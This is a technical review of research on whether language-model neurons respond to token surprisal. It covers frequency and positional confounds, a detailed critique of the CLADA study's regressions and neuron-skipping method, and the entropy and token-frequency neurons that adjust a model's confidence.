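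The first token can distort an analysis of the next token's surprisal even when the regression uses the full vector. Removing the dominant direction lowered the $R^2$ from 0.55 to 0.19 in Llama, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 in GPT-2. As with Llama's norm, much of the Llama regression's fit probably comes from first positions, here because the regression detects the marker at the start of each text. Refitting without first positions and special tokens would test this.

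Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token when the rest of the text contains little relevant information, and how much they put there varies from token to token. Unlike token frequency, this attention is part of the model's own computation and may depend on how predictable the current token is. Adding it to the regression could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, so it is better to report it separately.

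### Repetition, length, punctuation and topic

Repeated text is easier to predict partly because of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Niu and colleagues that this copying works less well for rare tokens. Repetition therefore lowers surprisal by an amount that depends on frequency, which a yes-or-no variable for repetition won't capture. The regression should include a term for repetition multiplied by rarity, and preferably the distance to the previous occurrence as well. The simplest check is to keep only the first occurrence of each token in a document.

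Token length causes the most trouble when researchers measure the surprisal of whole words. An untrained model gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities, so with a vocabulary of 256, each token has a surprisal of about 8 bits. A word split into seven tokens therefore has about 56 bits, compared with 8 for a one-token word, only because of how the words are split. Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from untrained models improved predictions of reading times, even when the baseline included word length and frequency. The improvement was largest with a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens. This effect probably also explains why surprisal in Pythia-70M had a correlation of 0.30 with rarity after a single training step.

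An analysis by token avoids this problem, but the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict, and neurons may respond to the fact that a token continues a word. Fitting the regression separately to tokens that begin a word and tokens that continue one helps with this.

Punctuation marks, digits and spaces are very frequent, and models may process them differently from words. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counts how often one kind of activation occurs on each token over 100 long documents. In Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the 50 tokens with the lowest average counts include the space, the tab, the line break, the comma and most of the digits. These tokens also differ in surprisal. A line break in a list may be almost certain, while the next digit of a telephone number is hard to guess. A correlation over all tokens could therefore come from differences between a few classes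 of token. Giving each class its own average in the regression removes these differences, and repeating the analysis on words alone shows how much of the correlation depended on them.

Topic is the hardest of these to measure. In the earlier example, a neuron responds to legal language and the sample contains one long, predictable contract. A researcher can detect this kind of effect by calculating one slope between documents and another within them. The first relates each document's average activation to its average surprisal. The second relates the activation and surprisal of individual tokens after subtracting their document's averages. A neuron that responds only to the document's topic will have a slope between documents but none within them.

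Topics can also change within a document, and words that fit the topic are easier to predict. Subtracting the average over the surrounding fifty tokens, instead of over the whole document, corrects for slower topic changes. Separating topic from expectation properly requires constructed texts like the restaurant stories of Krieger and colleagues.

### The case against controlling for frequency

The points above are a reason to control for frequency, but doing so can hide part of a real effect. A language model uses frequency to make its predictions, so a token can be surprising because it is rare, and controlling for frequency can remove the effect of that surprisal.

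There is good evidence that models use frequency in this way. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top-ranked predictions in early layers were mostly very frequent tokens. It read these predictions with TunedLens, a trained probe that turns a vector from the middle of the network into a next-token prediction. To check whether the probe caused this result, the researchers retrained it with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated. Some neurons, called token frequency neurons, also push the final prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies.

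The evidence from the frequency direction is weaker. In the LessWrong post, adding this direction to GPT-2 Small's last hidden vector shifted the model towards more common or rarer tokens, depending on the sign. In one example, the model's answer changed from "Paris" to "Cologne", and reversing the sign changed it to "London". But pushing the output to the extremes took multipliers above 1,000, while 100 or less is often enough for other features.

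The objection is right about some statistics and wrong about others. Suppose a neuron's magnitude depends only on surprisal, in a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.09. If rarity has no effect of its own, adding it to the regression leaves surprisal's coefficient $\gamma$ the same on average. What shrinks is the gain in fit from adding surprisal after rarity:

$$\Delta R^2 = 0.09 \times (1 - \rho^2)$$

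where $\rho$ is the correlation between surprisal and rarity. At 0.44, the figure for Pythia-12B, the gain is 0.073. At 0.61 it is 0.057, and at 0.953 it is only 0.008. The estimate of $\gamma$ also becomes less certain, with a standard error about three times as large at 0.953 as it would be if rarity and surprisal were unrelated. A small $\Delta R^2$ can therefore be a sign of heavy overlap between the predictors rather than a weak response to surprisal.

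The objection is strongest for neurons in early layers. They can use only an unfinished version of the prediction, and if that version depends mainly on frequency, the surprisal calculated from it is close to rarity. A neuron that responds to this early surprisal will look like a rarity neuron in a regression that uses the final surprisal. A researcher can calculate an early surprisal with TunedLens and include it as a predictor. But if it is almost identical to rarity, no regression on ordinary text can separate the two.

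When they are not identical, splitting surprisal into rarity and context gain gives a useful test. The researcher fits

$$y_t = a\, r_t - b\, g_t + \dots$$

If the neuron responds to surprisal as such, $a$ and $b$ should be equal, because it makes no difference whether a bit comes from rarity or from context. If it responds only to rarity, $b$ should be zero, and if only to context, $a$ should be zero. The fit is the same as in the regression with rarity and surprisal, because $b$ equals $\gamma$ and $a - b$ equals rarity's coefficient in that regression. Readers can therefore calculate $a$ and $b$ from any published table that gives both coefficients. In the invented example, rarity's coefficient would be about nine times as large as surprisal's, in standard units, which fits a neuron that responds mainly to rarity.

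The test needs accurate frequency counts. Errors in measured rarity make $a$ too small and can make $b$ nonzero even when context has no effect. Pythia is a good choice because researchers can count tokens in its actual training data.

Researchers who claim that neurons respond to surprisal should report the estimated effect with and without a control for token rarity, along with the correlation between surprisal and rarity. The choice of control hardly matters if the two estimates agree. When they differ, the raw estimate includes any contribution from frequency, direct or indirect, and the controlled estimate measures what context adds.

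A narrower claim may need only one of the two estimates. The controlled estimate is the relevant one for claiming that a neuron responds to how badly a token fits its context. It is also the relevant one for skipping neurons to save computation. A token's frequency can be looked up in a table before the model runs, so surprisal is worth using only if it predicts activations better than frequency does. The raw estimate is enough for finding places in a text where a neuron is likely to be active, because it doesn't matter then whether the neuron responds to rarity or to surprisal.

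## A published test read closely: cognitive load and activation in CLADA

Yang and colleagues claim to be the first to link surprisal and entropy to activation patterns in a language model. Their study appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in the *Findings* of the EACL conference in March 2026. Half of it covers regressions on activations in Llama-3-8B. The other half covers CLADA (Cognitive-Load-Aware Dynamic Activation), a method that speeds models up by skipping neurons. The number skipped depends on the current token's surprisal and entropy, and two constants in the method come directly from the regressions.

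The theory is that the beginning of a text sets up a pattern of active neurons, which then persists, and that difficult tokens disturb the pattern by activating extra neurons. Yang and colleagues compare these two processes to the N400 and the P600, which are brain responses, but they recorded no brain activity, so the comparison is only an analogy.

### Transplanting the beginning of a text

Independent evidence supports the first part of the theory. In *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, Dong, Chen and Chi (2024) found that the neurons with relatively large activations are mostly the same throughout a text, which they call flocking. Flocking occurred in nearly every layer, even on randomized input, but the set of neurons differed between texts.

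To test how much the beginning matters, Yang and colleagues moved it from one text to another. They took 2,000 samples from XSum, a collection of news articles, and made 2,000 sequences of shuffled tokens with the same proportions of parts of speech and punctuation. They then replaced the first part of text A with the first part of text B, at six lengths from 512 to 1,024 tokens. For each hybrid A′ they recorded the activations in layer 15 at token 2,049 and calculated how much closer the hybrid's pattern was to B's than A's had been:

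$$\Delta_{sim} = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(A', B)}{\mathrm{sim}(A, B)} - 1$$

If the similarity were 0.4 between A and B and 0.5 between A′ and B, the result would be 0.25. Six hybrids from each of 2,000 texts give 12,000 observations per regression. The predictors are the length of the transplanted part, the target token's surprisal, and the entropy of the distribution it came from. Each text also has its own constant (a fixed effect), which removes differences between texts.

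The table gives the coefficients and the bracketed values that Yang and colleagues print beside them. Adjusted $R^2$ is $R^2$ with a small penalty for each predictor.

| Text | Transplanted length | Surprisal | Entropy | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.91 (20.16) | | | 0.12 |
| Natural | 4.03 (21.37) | −0.85 (−8.19) | | 0.16 |
| Natural | 3.69 (18.84) | −0.80 (−8.13) | −0.12 (−5.87) | 0.16 |
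| Shuffled | 4.12 (22.03) | | | 0.13 |
| Shuffled | 4.05 (21.53) | −0.02 (−0.26) | | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | 3.75 (19.22) | −0.09 (−0.14) | −0.36 (−4.38) | 0.17 |

The hybrid's pattern came closer to B's as the transplanted part got longer. In natural text, the shift was smaller when the target token had high surprisal. Adding surprisal raised adjusted $R^2$ from 0.12 to 0.16, and then adding entropy made no visible difference. Both predictors were on a normalized scale from about 0 to 1, with standard deviations of 0.31 for surprisal and 0.45 for entropy. A rise of one standard deviation lowered the outcome by about 0.25 for surprisal and 0.05 for entropy.

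### A change in similarity is not a change in strength

The outcome in each of these regressions is the similarity between two activation patterns, so none of them tests whether neurons activate more strongly on surprising tokens. Cosine similarity, which Yang and colleagues used as a second measure, doesn't change if every activation in a pattern doubles.

The outcome doesn't show how many neurons are active either. Suppose a layer has three neurons and text B's activations are 3, 3 and 0. A hybrid with the same activations has a cosine similarity of 1 with B. If the third neuron also becomes active, giving 3, 3 and 3, the similarity falls to 0.82. If the second neuron becomes inactive instead, giving 3, 0 and 0, it falls to 0.71. A lower similarity can therefore mean that more neurons are active or that fewer are.

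Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tokens with high surprisal or entropy activate "emergent neurons", which disrupt the activation pattern set by the beginning of the sequence. They don't report how the number of neurons above a threshold, or the neurons' write norms, vary with surprisal, though either measurement could have tested this conclusion.

### What else could produce the surprisal coefficient

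Replacing the beginning of a text changes the surprisal of what follows. Suppose an article introduces a minister in its first paragraph and rarely mentions her again before her name appears at token 2,049. If another article's opening replaces that paragraph, the name becomes harder to predict, and the activations at the name change because the model can no longer attend to the first mention. The regression controls for how many tokens were replaced but not for what they contained, so losing the first mention could affect both surprisal and similarity even if no neuron responds to surprisal.

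The problem is serious here because the fixed effects leave only differences between the six hybrids of one text. If token 2,049 is the same in all six, every difference in its surprisal comes from the transplant. These differences may be tiny, since at least 1,024 tokens of the original text still come just before that token. Yang and colleagues normalized surprisal within each "sequence". If that means rescaling each text's six values to the same range, a difference of 0.01 bits in one text counts as much as a difference of 5 bits in another.

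The regressions have no term for token frequency, which would normally be a major gap. The fixed effects already account for frequency if the token is the same in all six hybrids. However, Yang and colleagues list every sequence as 2,048 tokens long, so token 2,049 might be one that the model generated. It could then differ between hybrids, and the missing frequency term would matter.

Surprisal had no detectable effect in the shuffled texts, but its real values may have varied too little there to reveal one. Almost every token in shuffled text is hard to predict, whatever the first 1,000 tokens were. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the effect is specific to natural language, though Yang and colleagues take it as evidence that it is.

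### Numbers that do not fit together

The argument for a separate effect of cognitive load begins with the transplanted length, whose coefficient was 4.12 in shuffled text and 3.91 in natural text. Yang and colleagues suggest that cognitive load interferes with the pattern in natural text. The bracketed values appear to be t-statistics, since some are negative and a standard error can't be. Dividing each coefficient by its t-statistic gives standard errors of about 0.19 for both. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is

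$$\sqrt{0.187^2 + 0.194^2} \approx 0.27$$

The difference of 0.21 is therefore only about 0.8 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. It shrinks to 0.02 when surprisal is added to the regression, as the theory predicts, but a difference this uncertain could also shrink for other reasons.

*MOYU* (2024), an earlier study of the same persistence, also found it stronger in random word lists than in ordinary text. It attributes the persistence to a few early tokens that strongly influence later ones (known as heavy hitters), and doesn't invoke cognitive load. It treats the stronger effect in random lists as evidence that the persistence doesn't depend on meaning.

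Yang and colleagues call entropy's effect in shuffled text non-significant ($p > 0.1$), but the bracketed value is −4.38, and a t-statistic of that size would make $p$ smaller than 0.0001. The coefficient is also three times as large as in natural text. If −4.38 is correct, entropy's effect is not specific to natural language. The paper's conclusion may stand if the value is a misprint, but the same problem occurs in the regression with cosine similarity, where the value is −4.25.

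Surprisal in shuffled text has the opposite problem. Its t-statistic is only −0.26, yet adding it raised adjusted $R^2$ from 0.13 to 0.15. With ordinary standard errors, a predictor raises adjusted $R^2$ only if its t-statistic has an absolute value above 1. A rise this big with 12,000 observations should come with an absolute value above 10, even allowing for rounding.

The regressions also include a variable called "Token_len", which equals 2,048 for every sequence. A regression with an intercept can't estimate the effect of a variable that never changes, but the published coefficients for Token_len range from 10.14 to 13.90, all with bracketed values of about 5.

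The main similarity measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two matrices. The preprint by Yang and colleagues defines it as

$$\mathrm{sim}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They recorded one token per text, so each matrix has a single row, and the formula then gives exactly 1 for any two patterns. The outcome would be zero in all 12,000 cases. They must have calculated something else, perhaps after rearranging the numbers into several rows, but they don't describe such a step. Cosine similarity works for single rows, and its coefficients were almost the same, including −0.80 for surprisal and −0.12 for entropy in natural text.

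In their abstract, Yang and colleagues cite an $R^2$ of 0.17 as evidence for their theory. The only regression with that $R^2$ is the one on shuffled text, where they say surprisal and entropy have no significant effect.

### From the regression to a rule for skipping neurons

CLADA first chooses a base threshold for each layer. The method drops every neuron whose write norm is below the threshold, and the base threshold is the highest one at which the dropped neurons' combined output averages no more than 20 per cent of the length of the layer's full output. Yang and colleagues then adjust it for each token:

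$$\tau_t = \tau_{base}\left[1 + 0.80 \cdot I(s_t > \tau_s) + 0.12 \cdot I(H_t > \tau_H)\right]$$

$I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The cutoffs $\tau_s$ and $\tau_H$ are the medians of surprisal and entropy in the text so far. The threshold stays the same for a token below both medians. It is multiplied by 1.12 if only entropy is above its median, by 1.80 if only surprisal is, and by 1.92 if both are.

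A higher threshold keeps fewer neurons. If the base threshold is 1 and four neurons have write norms of 0.6, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4, the model uses three of them on an easy token but only one on a token above both medians. This is the reverse of the theory, in which difficult tokens bring in extra neurons.

The cause may be lost minus signs. The constants 0.80 and 0.12 are the regression coefficients for natural text, but both coefficients were negative. With the signs restored, the factor for a difficult token would be 1 − 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.08, and the model would keep nearly all its neurons. The code is public, so readers should be able to check which version produced the results.

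Even with the right sign, there is no clear reason to use these numbers. A coefficient of −0.80 means that the relative change in similarity falls by 0.80 when normalized surprisal rises by 1, which doesn't imply that a threshold on write norms should change by 80 per cent when surprisal passes its median. The estimates also come from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, but Yang and colleagues tested the method on six models, some from other families.

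### Speed and accuracy

Yang and colleagues claim an average speedup of 20 per cent with less than 2 per cent loss of accuracy. The speed claim fits their measurements. With about half the neurons skipped, generating 1,024 tokens after a prompt of the same length took 16 to 21 per cent less time than with the full model, across four models. Scores fell by less than 2 points in all but one of 54 comparisons (six models on nine benchmarks). For the smallest model, though, a loss of a few points or less could be a large share of the original score. Its score on XSum summaries fell by 13 per cent, from 12.89 to 11.23.

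CLADA's main competitor is Griffin, which Dong and colleagues built on flocking. Griffin picks half of each layer's neurons while it reads the prompt and uses only those to generate its response. It was slightly faster than CLADA on short prompts and slightly slower on very long ones. CLADA usually had better scores in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but some of the Griffin scores there are lower than the ones Dong and colleagues published. With the original Griffin scores for Llama 2 7B, each method wins on four benchmarks and they tie on one, although CLADA's two largest wins are bigger than any of Griffin's.

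Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out how much surprisal and entropy contribute. The table gives the percentage of the full model's score that each version retained and the generation time for Llama-3-8B. The percentages match their results for that model.

| Version | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-C | XSum | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLADA | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 64.0 |
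| No surprisal or entropy adjustment | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 62.8 |
| No prefix-based selection | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 63.3 |

Removing the adjustment lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, somewhat less than the 2.4 to 3.4 per cent stated in the paper's text. Removing the part based on the beginning of the input text lowered accuracy by at least 17 points, so most of CLADA's accuracy has little to do with surprisal.

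The direction of the smaller loss is also puzzling. If the adjustment raises thresholds, as in the equation, removing it keeps more neurons, which should make the model slower and, if anything, more accurate. Instead, the model became faster and less accurate. It could be faster because it no longer has to update the thresholds for every token, but the loss of accuracy fits better with an adjustment that lowers thresholds on difficult tokens.

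An appendix compares CLADA with simpler ways of choosing neurons, again on Llama-3-8B.

| Method | BoolQ accuracy | XSum score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 80.76 | 29.62 | 81.31 |
| CLADA | 80.39 | 29.47 | 64.03 |
| Surprisal only | 78.73 | 27.82 | 62.84 |
| Entropy only | 77.37 | 27.36 | 63.82 |
| Top half by activation norm | 78.84 | 27.84 | 75.28 |
| Top half by magnitude | 75.26 | 24.47 | 63.32 |

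CLADA has the best balance of speed and accuracy in this comparison. But selection by activation norm, which uses neither surprisal nor entropy, was about as accurate as surprisal alone, though much slower. The versions that used surprisal or entropy alone retained 92 to 94 per cent of the full model's XSum score, less than the 98.3 per cent retained with no adjustment. It would be strange if each measure did harm alone but the two together helped. Perhaps the single-measure versions also lacked the base threshold, but Yang and colleagues don't define those versions.

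An older method's results cast more doubt on the benefit of surprisal. *First Activations Matter* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that selects neurons while the model processes the prompt, using a threshold for each layer and no surprisal or entropy term. Three of its authors later worked on CLADA. On the same six models and nine benchmarks, 53 of its 54 scores are identical to CLADA's to two decimal places. Two methods that skip different neurons are unlikely to agree so closely, so these scores can't be evidence that surprisal helped. They also contradict the test in which removing surprisal and entropy lowered scores by up to 2.5 points, because the older method used neither and matched CLADA's Llama-3-8B scores exactly. Yang and colleagues don't mention the match, and as of October 2026 there seems to be no published replication or reply that might explain it.

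### Why a useful rule would not confirm the theory

If the adjustment does improve accuracy, and the code lowers the threshold on difficult tokens, the reason could be that uncertain predictions are easier to change. Dropping some neurons will probably leave "coffee" in first place if the model gives it a probability of 0.97, but even a small error can put "tea" first if "coffee" has 0.31 and "tea" has 0.30. G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens tend to leave the model less certain about what comes next, so keeping more neurons after a surprising token would protect the predictions most likely to change. This could improve accuracy even if surprisal had no relation to how many neurons were active or how strongly.

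The benefit might also come from varying the threshold, regardless of what it varies with. The alternatives in the appendix keep the same fraction of neurons for every token, so they don't test this. A better control would apply the same four factors (1, 1.12, 1.80 and 1.92) as often as CLADA does, but to randomly chosen tokens. Another control would choose the factor by token frequency. If either did as well as CLADA, surprisal would be unnecessary.

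Other methods choose neurons without any theory about difficult tokens. *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, for instance, describes one that uses attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the output. Attribution is more relevant than activation size to deciding which neurons to skip, because a neuron can have a large activation on a surprising token and still make little difference to the prediction.

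## Neurons that set the model's confidence

A neuron can change how certain a model's prediction is while having almost no effect on any particular token's logit. Interpretability researchers call these entropy neurons. Their activations partly cause the entropy that a correlation test would use to predict those activations.

### How a neuron can raise entropy

Some directions in the residual stream have little direct effect on any logit, because the unembedding maps them to nearly zero. If a neuron writes a large vector in one of these directions, it makes the residual-stream vector longer without favoring any token. The final normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the mean-subtracted vector. This shrinks the components that determine the logits, so the logits get smaller and closer together. The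 softmax then produces more even probabilities, which have higher entropy.

Suppose the vector has a length of 10, all of it in directions that the unembedding does read, and gives three tokens the logits 2, 1 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} \approx 20$, so the normalization divides by twice as much as before and the logits are halved. (Some models add constants after the division, which this example leaves out.)

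| Token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal if it comes (bits) | Halved logit | New probability | New surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.70 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 3.47 | 0 | 0.19 | 2.42 |

Entropy rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, but A is still the most probable token. Surprisal is 0.39 bits higher if A comes next and 1.05 bits lower if C does. The neuron therefore increases surprisal a little when the model is right and reduces it more when the model is badly wrong. This reduces average surprisal only if the original probabilities were overconfident.

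The neuron has to add a long vector to have much effect. Adding a vector half as long as the existing one, at right angles to it, increases the total length by only 12 per cent and shrinks the logits by about 11 per cent.

### A search for neurons that recur

The first entropy neuron to get that name turned up in a study of a different question. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, wanted to know whether separately trained models end up with the same neurons. They took five GPT-2 models that had started training from different random weights, ran them on 100 million tokens, and found each neuron's best match in every other model. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

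$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the same correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. In a GPT-2 Medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

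Universal neurons are typically inactive on most tokens and very active on a few. Many respond to a simple feature, such as a particular word, a comma in the previous token, certain positions in the text, or medical writing. The activations of several of these neurons would correlate with surprisal because it also varies with token frequency, position and topic, but none of them responds to surprisal itself.

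A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and mostly stay universal, especially in later layers. It also reports that zeroing their outputs clearly changed the model's predictions, while zeroing the outputs of all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. The great majority of neurons are non-universal, so if they were all zeroed at once, the result is surprising and needs an independent check.

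Gurnee and colleagues found the entropy neuron while examining neurons with very large weights. Training had penalized large weights, so they expected the neurons that kept them to be important. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. Only this variation can change the probabilities directly, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values, the divisor in the final normalization rose steeply and entropy rose with it, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Twenty randomly chosen neurons had much smaller effects.

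One layer earlier, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose output vector points almost opposite to the first neuron's (cosine similarity −0.89). Raising its activation lowered entropy. This makes sense if the residual stream already has some length in the ignored direction. If that length is 8, for example, adding 3 makes it 11, while subtracting 3 leaves 5. The same arithmetic might explain why raising the first neuron's activation occasionally lowered entropy, which they noticed but did not explain. They also warned that fixing an activation by hand does not show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text.

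### Total effect and direct effect

Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits through the unembedding. The strength drops to nearly zero around the 755th of the 768 directions, so about a dozen directions barely affect the logits. Six neurons in the last layer write almost entirely in those directions.

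They then measured how much of each neuron's influence goes through the normalization. For each token, they replaced the neuron's activation $a$ with its average $\bar{a}$, which changes the final residual-stream vector $x$ to

$$x' = x + (\bar{a} - a)\,w_{out}$$

The total effect (TE) is the average absolute change in the next token's surprisal. For the direct effect (DE), they made the same replacement but kept the divisor at its original value, so that the neuron could affect only the logits it writes to:

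$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\left|s_{t+1} - s'_{t+1}\right|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\left|s_{t+1} - s^{\text{fixed}}_{t+1}\right|, \qquad \text{share} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

If the total effect is 0.010 nats and the direct effect is 0.002, the share that goes through the normalization is 80 per cent. It was around 80 per cent for the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Among 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. ("Share" is a loose term here. The direct effect can exceed the total effect when the two routes partly cancel, and the result is then negative.)

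The difference between model families may come from how they were trained. Stolfo and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160M trained with and without dropout, a method that randomly switches off some values during training. With dropout, the ten or so directions that the unembedding weights least had even less weight, which would make it easier for entropy neurons to work. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it does not rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

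### Entropy neurons in repeated text

When a passage repeats, induction heads copy from the first occurrence, and the model becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 200-token inputs, each made of a 100-token passage followed by its repeat. Entropy and surprisal fell sharply in the second half, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The most influential one, neuron 2378 in the last layer, activated more strongly. When they capped its activation at its average from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to another 70 per cent. In web text with naturally repeated sequences of six tokens, the drop was up to 20 per cent.

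They also found that the main induction head partly drives this neuron. Forcing the head to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's average activation in the second half from about 9 to about 4. But when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token is being copied, so most of the neuron's response seems to depend on a general signal that the text is repeating. The evidence is preliminary, since adding the same average output in the first half did little. Other components probably have to detect the repetition too.

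Another entropy neuron, number 2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeated passage, where copying the earlier text is most likely to be wrong. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith" and then "Mr." appears again, the next name could easily be a different one.

On ordinary text, neuron 2378 slightly raised surprisal when the model was right and prevented some very large values when the model was confidently wrong, as it did in the three-token example. In one case, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting spike in surprisal. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had a similar effect.

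### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues described a second kind of neuron, the token frequency neuron, which changes confidence by acting on the logits directly. These neurons move the model's prediction towards or away from a distribution in which each token's probability is proportional to its frequency. This distribution is the best prediction a model can make without using the context.

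They do so along one direction in the space of logits. Let $v$ be the vector of all tokens' log frequencies, with the average subtracted. Adding $0.5v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by the square root of its frequency, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If one token is 10,000 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore grows by a factor of 100.

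To measure how much of a neuron's effect runs along this direction, Stolfo and colleagues again replaced its activation with its average, which changed the logits from $l$ to $l'$. They then restored only the part of the logits that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l') \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Any change in surprisal that remains after this does not depend on the frequency direction, and it replaces the direct effect in the formula for the share. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, the share along the frequency direction reached about 0.6 for some neurons. The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how far each neuron moved the model's prediction from the frequency distribution. In Pythia, some token frequency neurons moved it about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons moved it considerably more.

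The neuron Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely is number 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M. When it activates more strongly, its output vector surprisingly makes common tokens less probable, which brings the model's prediction closer to the token frequency distribution. They infer that this happens because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

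This neuron raised entropy on ordinary text when the model's top prediction was correct. But on repeated text, capping its activation raised entropy, so there the neuron was making the model more confident.

### What later studies confirmed and limited

Removing the normalization directly tests the mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. They confirmed that the entropy neurons are inactive in the resulting models. The mechanism predicts this, because extra length in ignored directions has no effect when the divisor is fixed.

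In the same experiment, models without these neurons did nearly as well on average when the text was filtered to remove characters missing from the fine-tuning data. Their average surprisal was only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model of each size, though longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On unfiltered text, the largest model had a median surprisal of 1.09 nats but an average of 130, because it was wildly overconfident on a few sequences. Entropy neurons might have limited such errors, but the experiment removed every effect of normalization at once, so it can't isolate their contribution.

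Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*Context Copying Modulation*, 2025) found entropy neurons in newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested whether they restrain copying. Their prompts state a falsehood, then repeat it without its last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from what it learned in training, or say something else. When the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average activations, 2.5 per cent of answers of this third kind switched to copying, compared with 0.3 per cent for random sets of 12 neurons. For entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, the figure was 6.2 per cent.

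This supports the results on repeated text, but the effect on factual answers was tiny. In Phi-1.5, only 0.4 per cent of the answers based on learned knowledge switched to copying, compared with 0.2 per cent for random sets of neurons. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, about 8 or 9 per cent of the random sets changed the source of the answers at least as often as the entropy neurons did. Smaller logits alone can't cause these switches, because dividing every logit by the same number never changes which is largest. The switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects or from the constants that some models add after the division.

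Tighidet and colleagues also had to drop large output weights as a criterion, because the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B had shorter output vectors ($w_{out}$) than other neurons. Llama's neurons are gated, so the length of $w_{out}$ has no fixed meaning by itself, and a large write norm is a safer criterion.

The clearest negative result concerns post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant and often changes how confident it is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) picked ten entropy neurons in each of several models before and after post-training. In five comparisons across Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, eight to ten of the neurons were the same before and after, with nearly the same weights. Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

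Their evidence rules out less than that. They compared output weights but recorded no activations, and a neuron with unchanged output weights can still be more active if post-training has changed earlier layers. They also chose neurons from the quarter with the largest output weights, which would miss entropy neurons like those Tighidet and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Still, the result makes it unlikely that post-training works by building a new set of these neurons. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy and token frequency neurons as mechanisms for adjusting output probabilities, separate from the computation of confidence that a model states in words, such as "I'm 90 per cent sure".

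### What a correlation test would find

These neurons would barely change an average taken over a whole layer. If the activation magnitudes of all six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small rose by 5, the average over the last layer's 3,072 neurons would rise by only about 0.01. The average write norm would rise more, since these neurons have long output vectors in GPT-2, but testing neurons one at a time is more reliable. Delisle and Tan found that the norm of the residual stream in the middle layers is almost unrelated to entropy, but that measurement does not include the effect of these neurons, which add their length at the end of the network.

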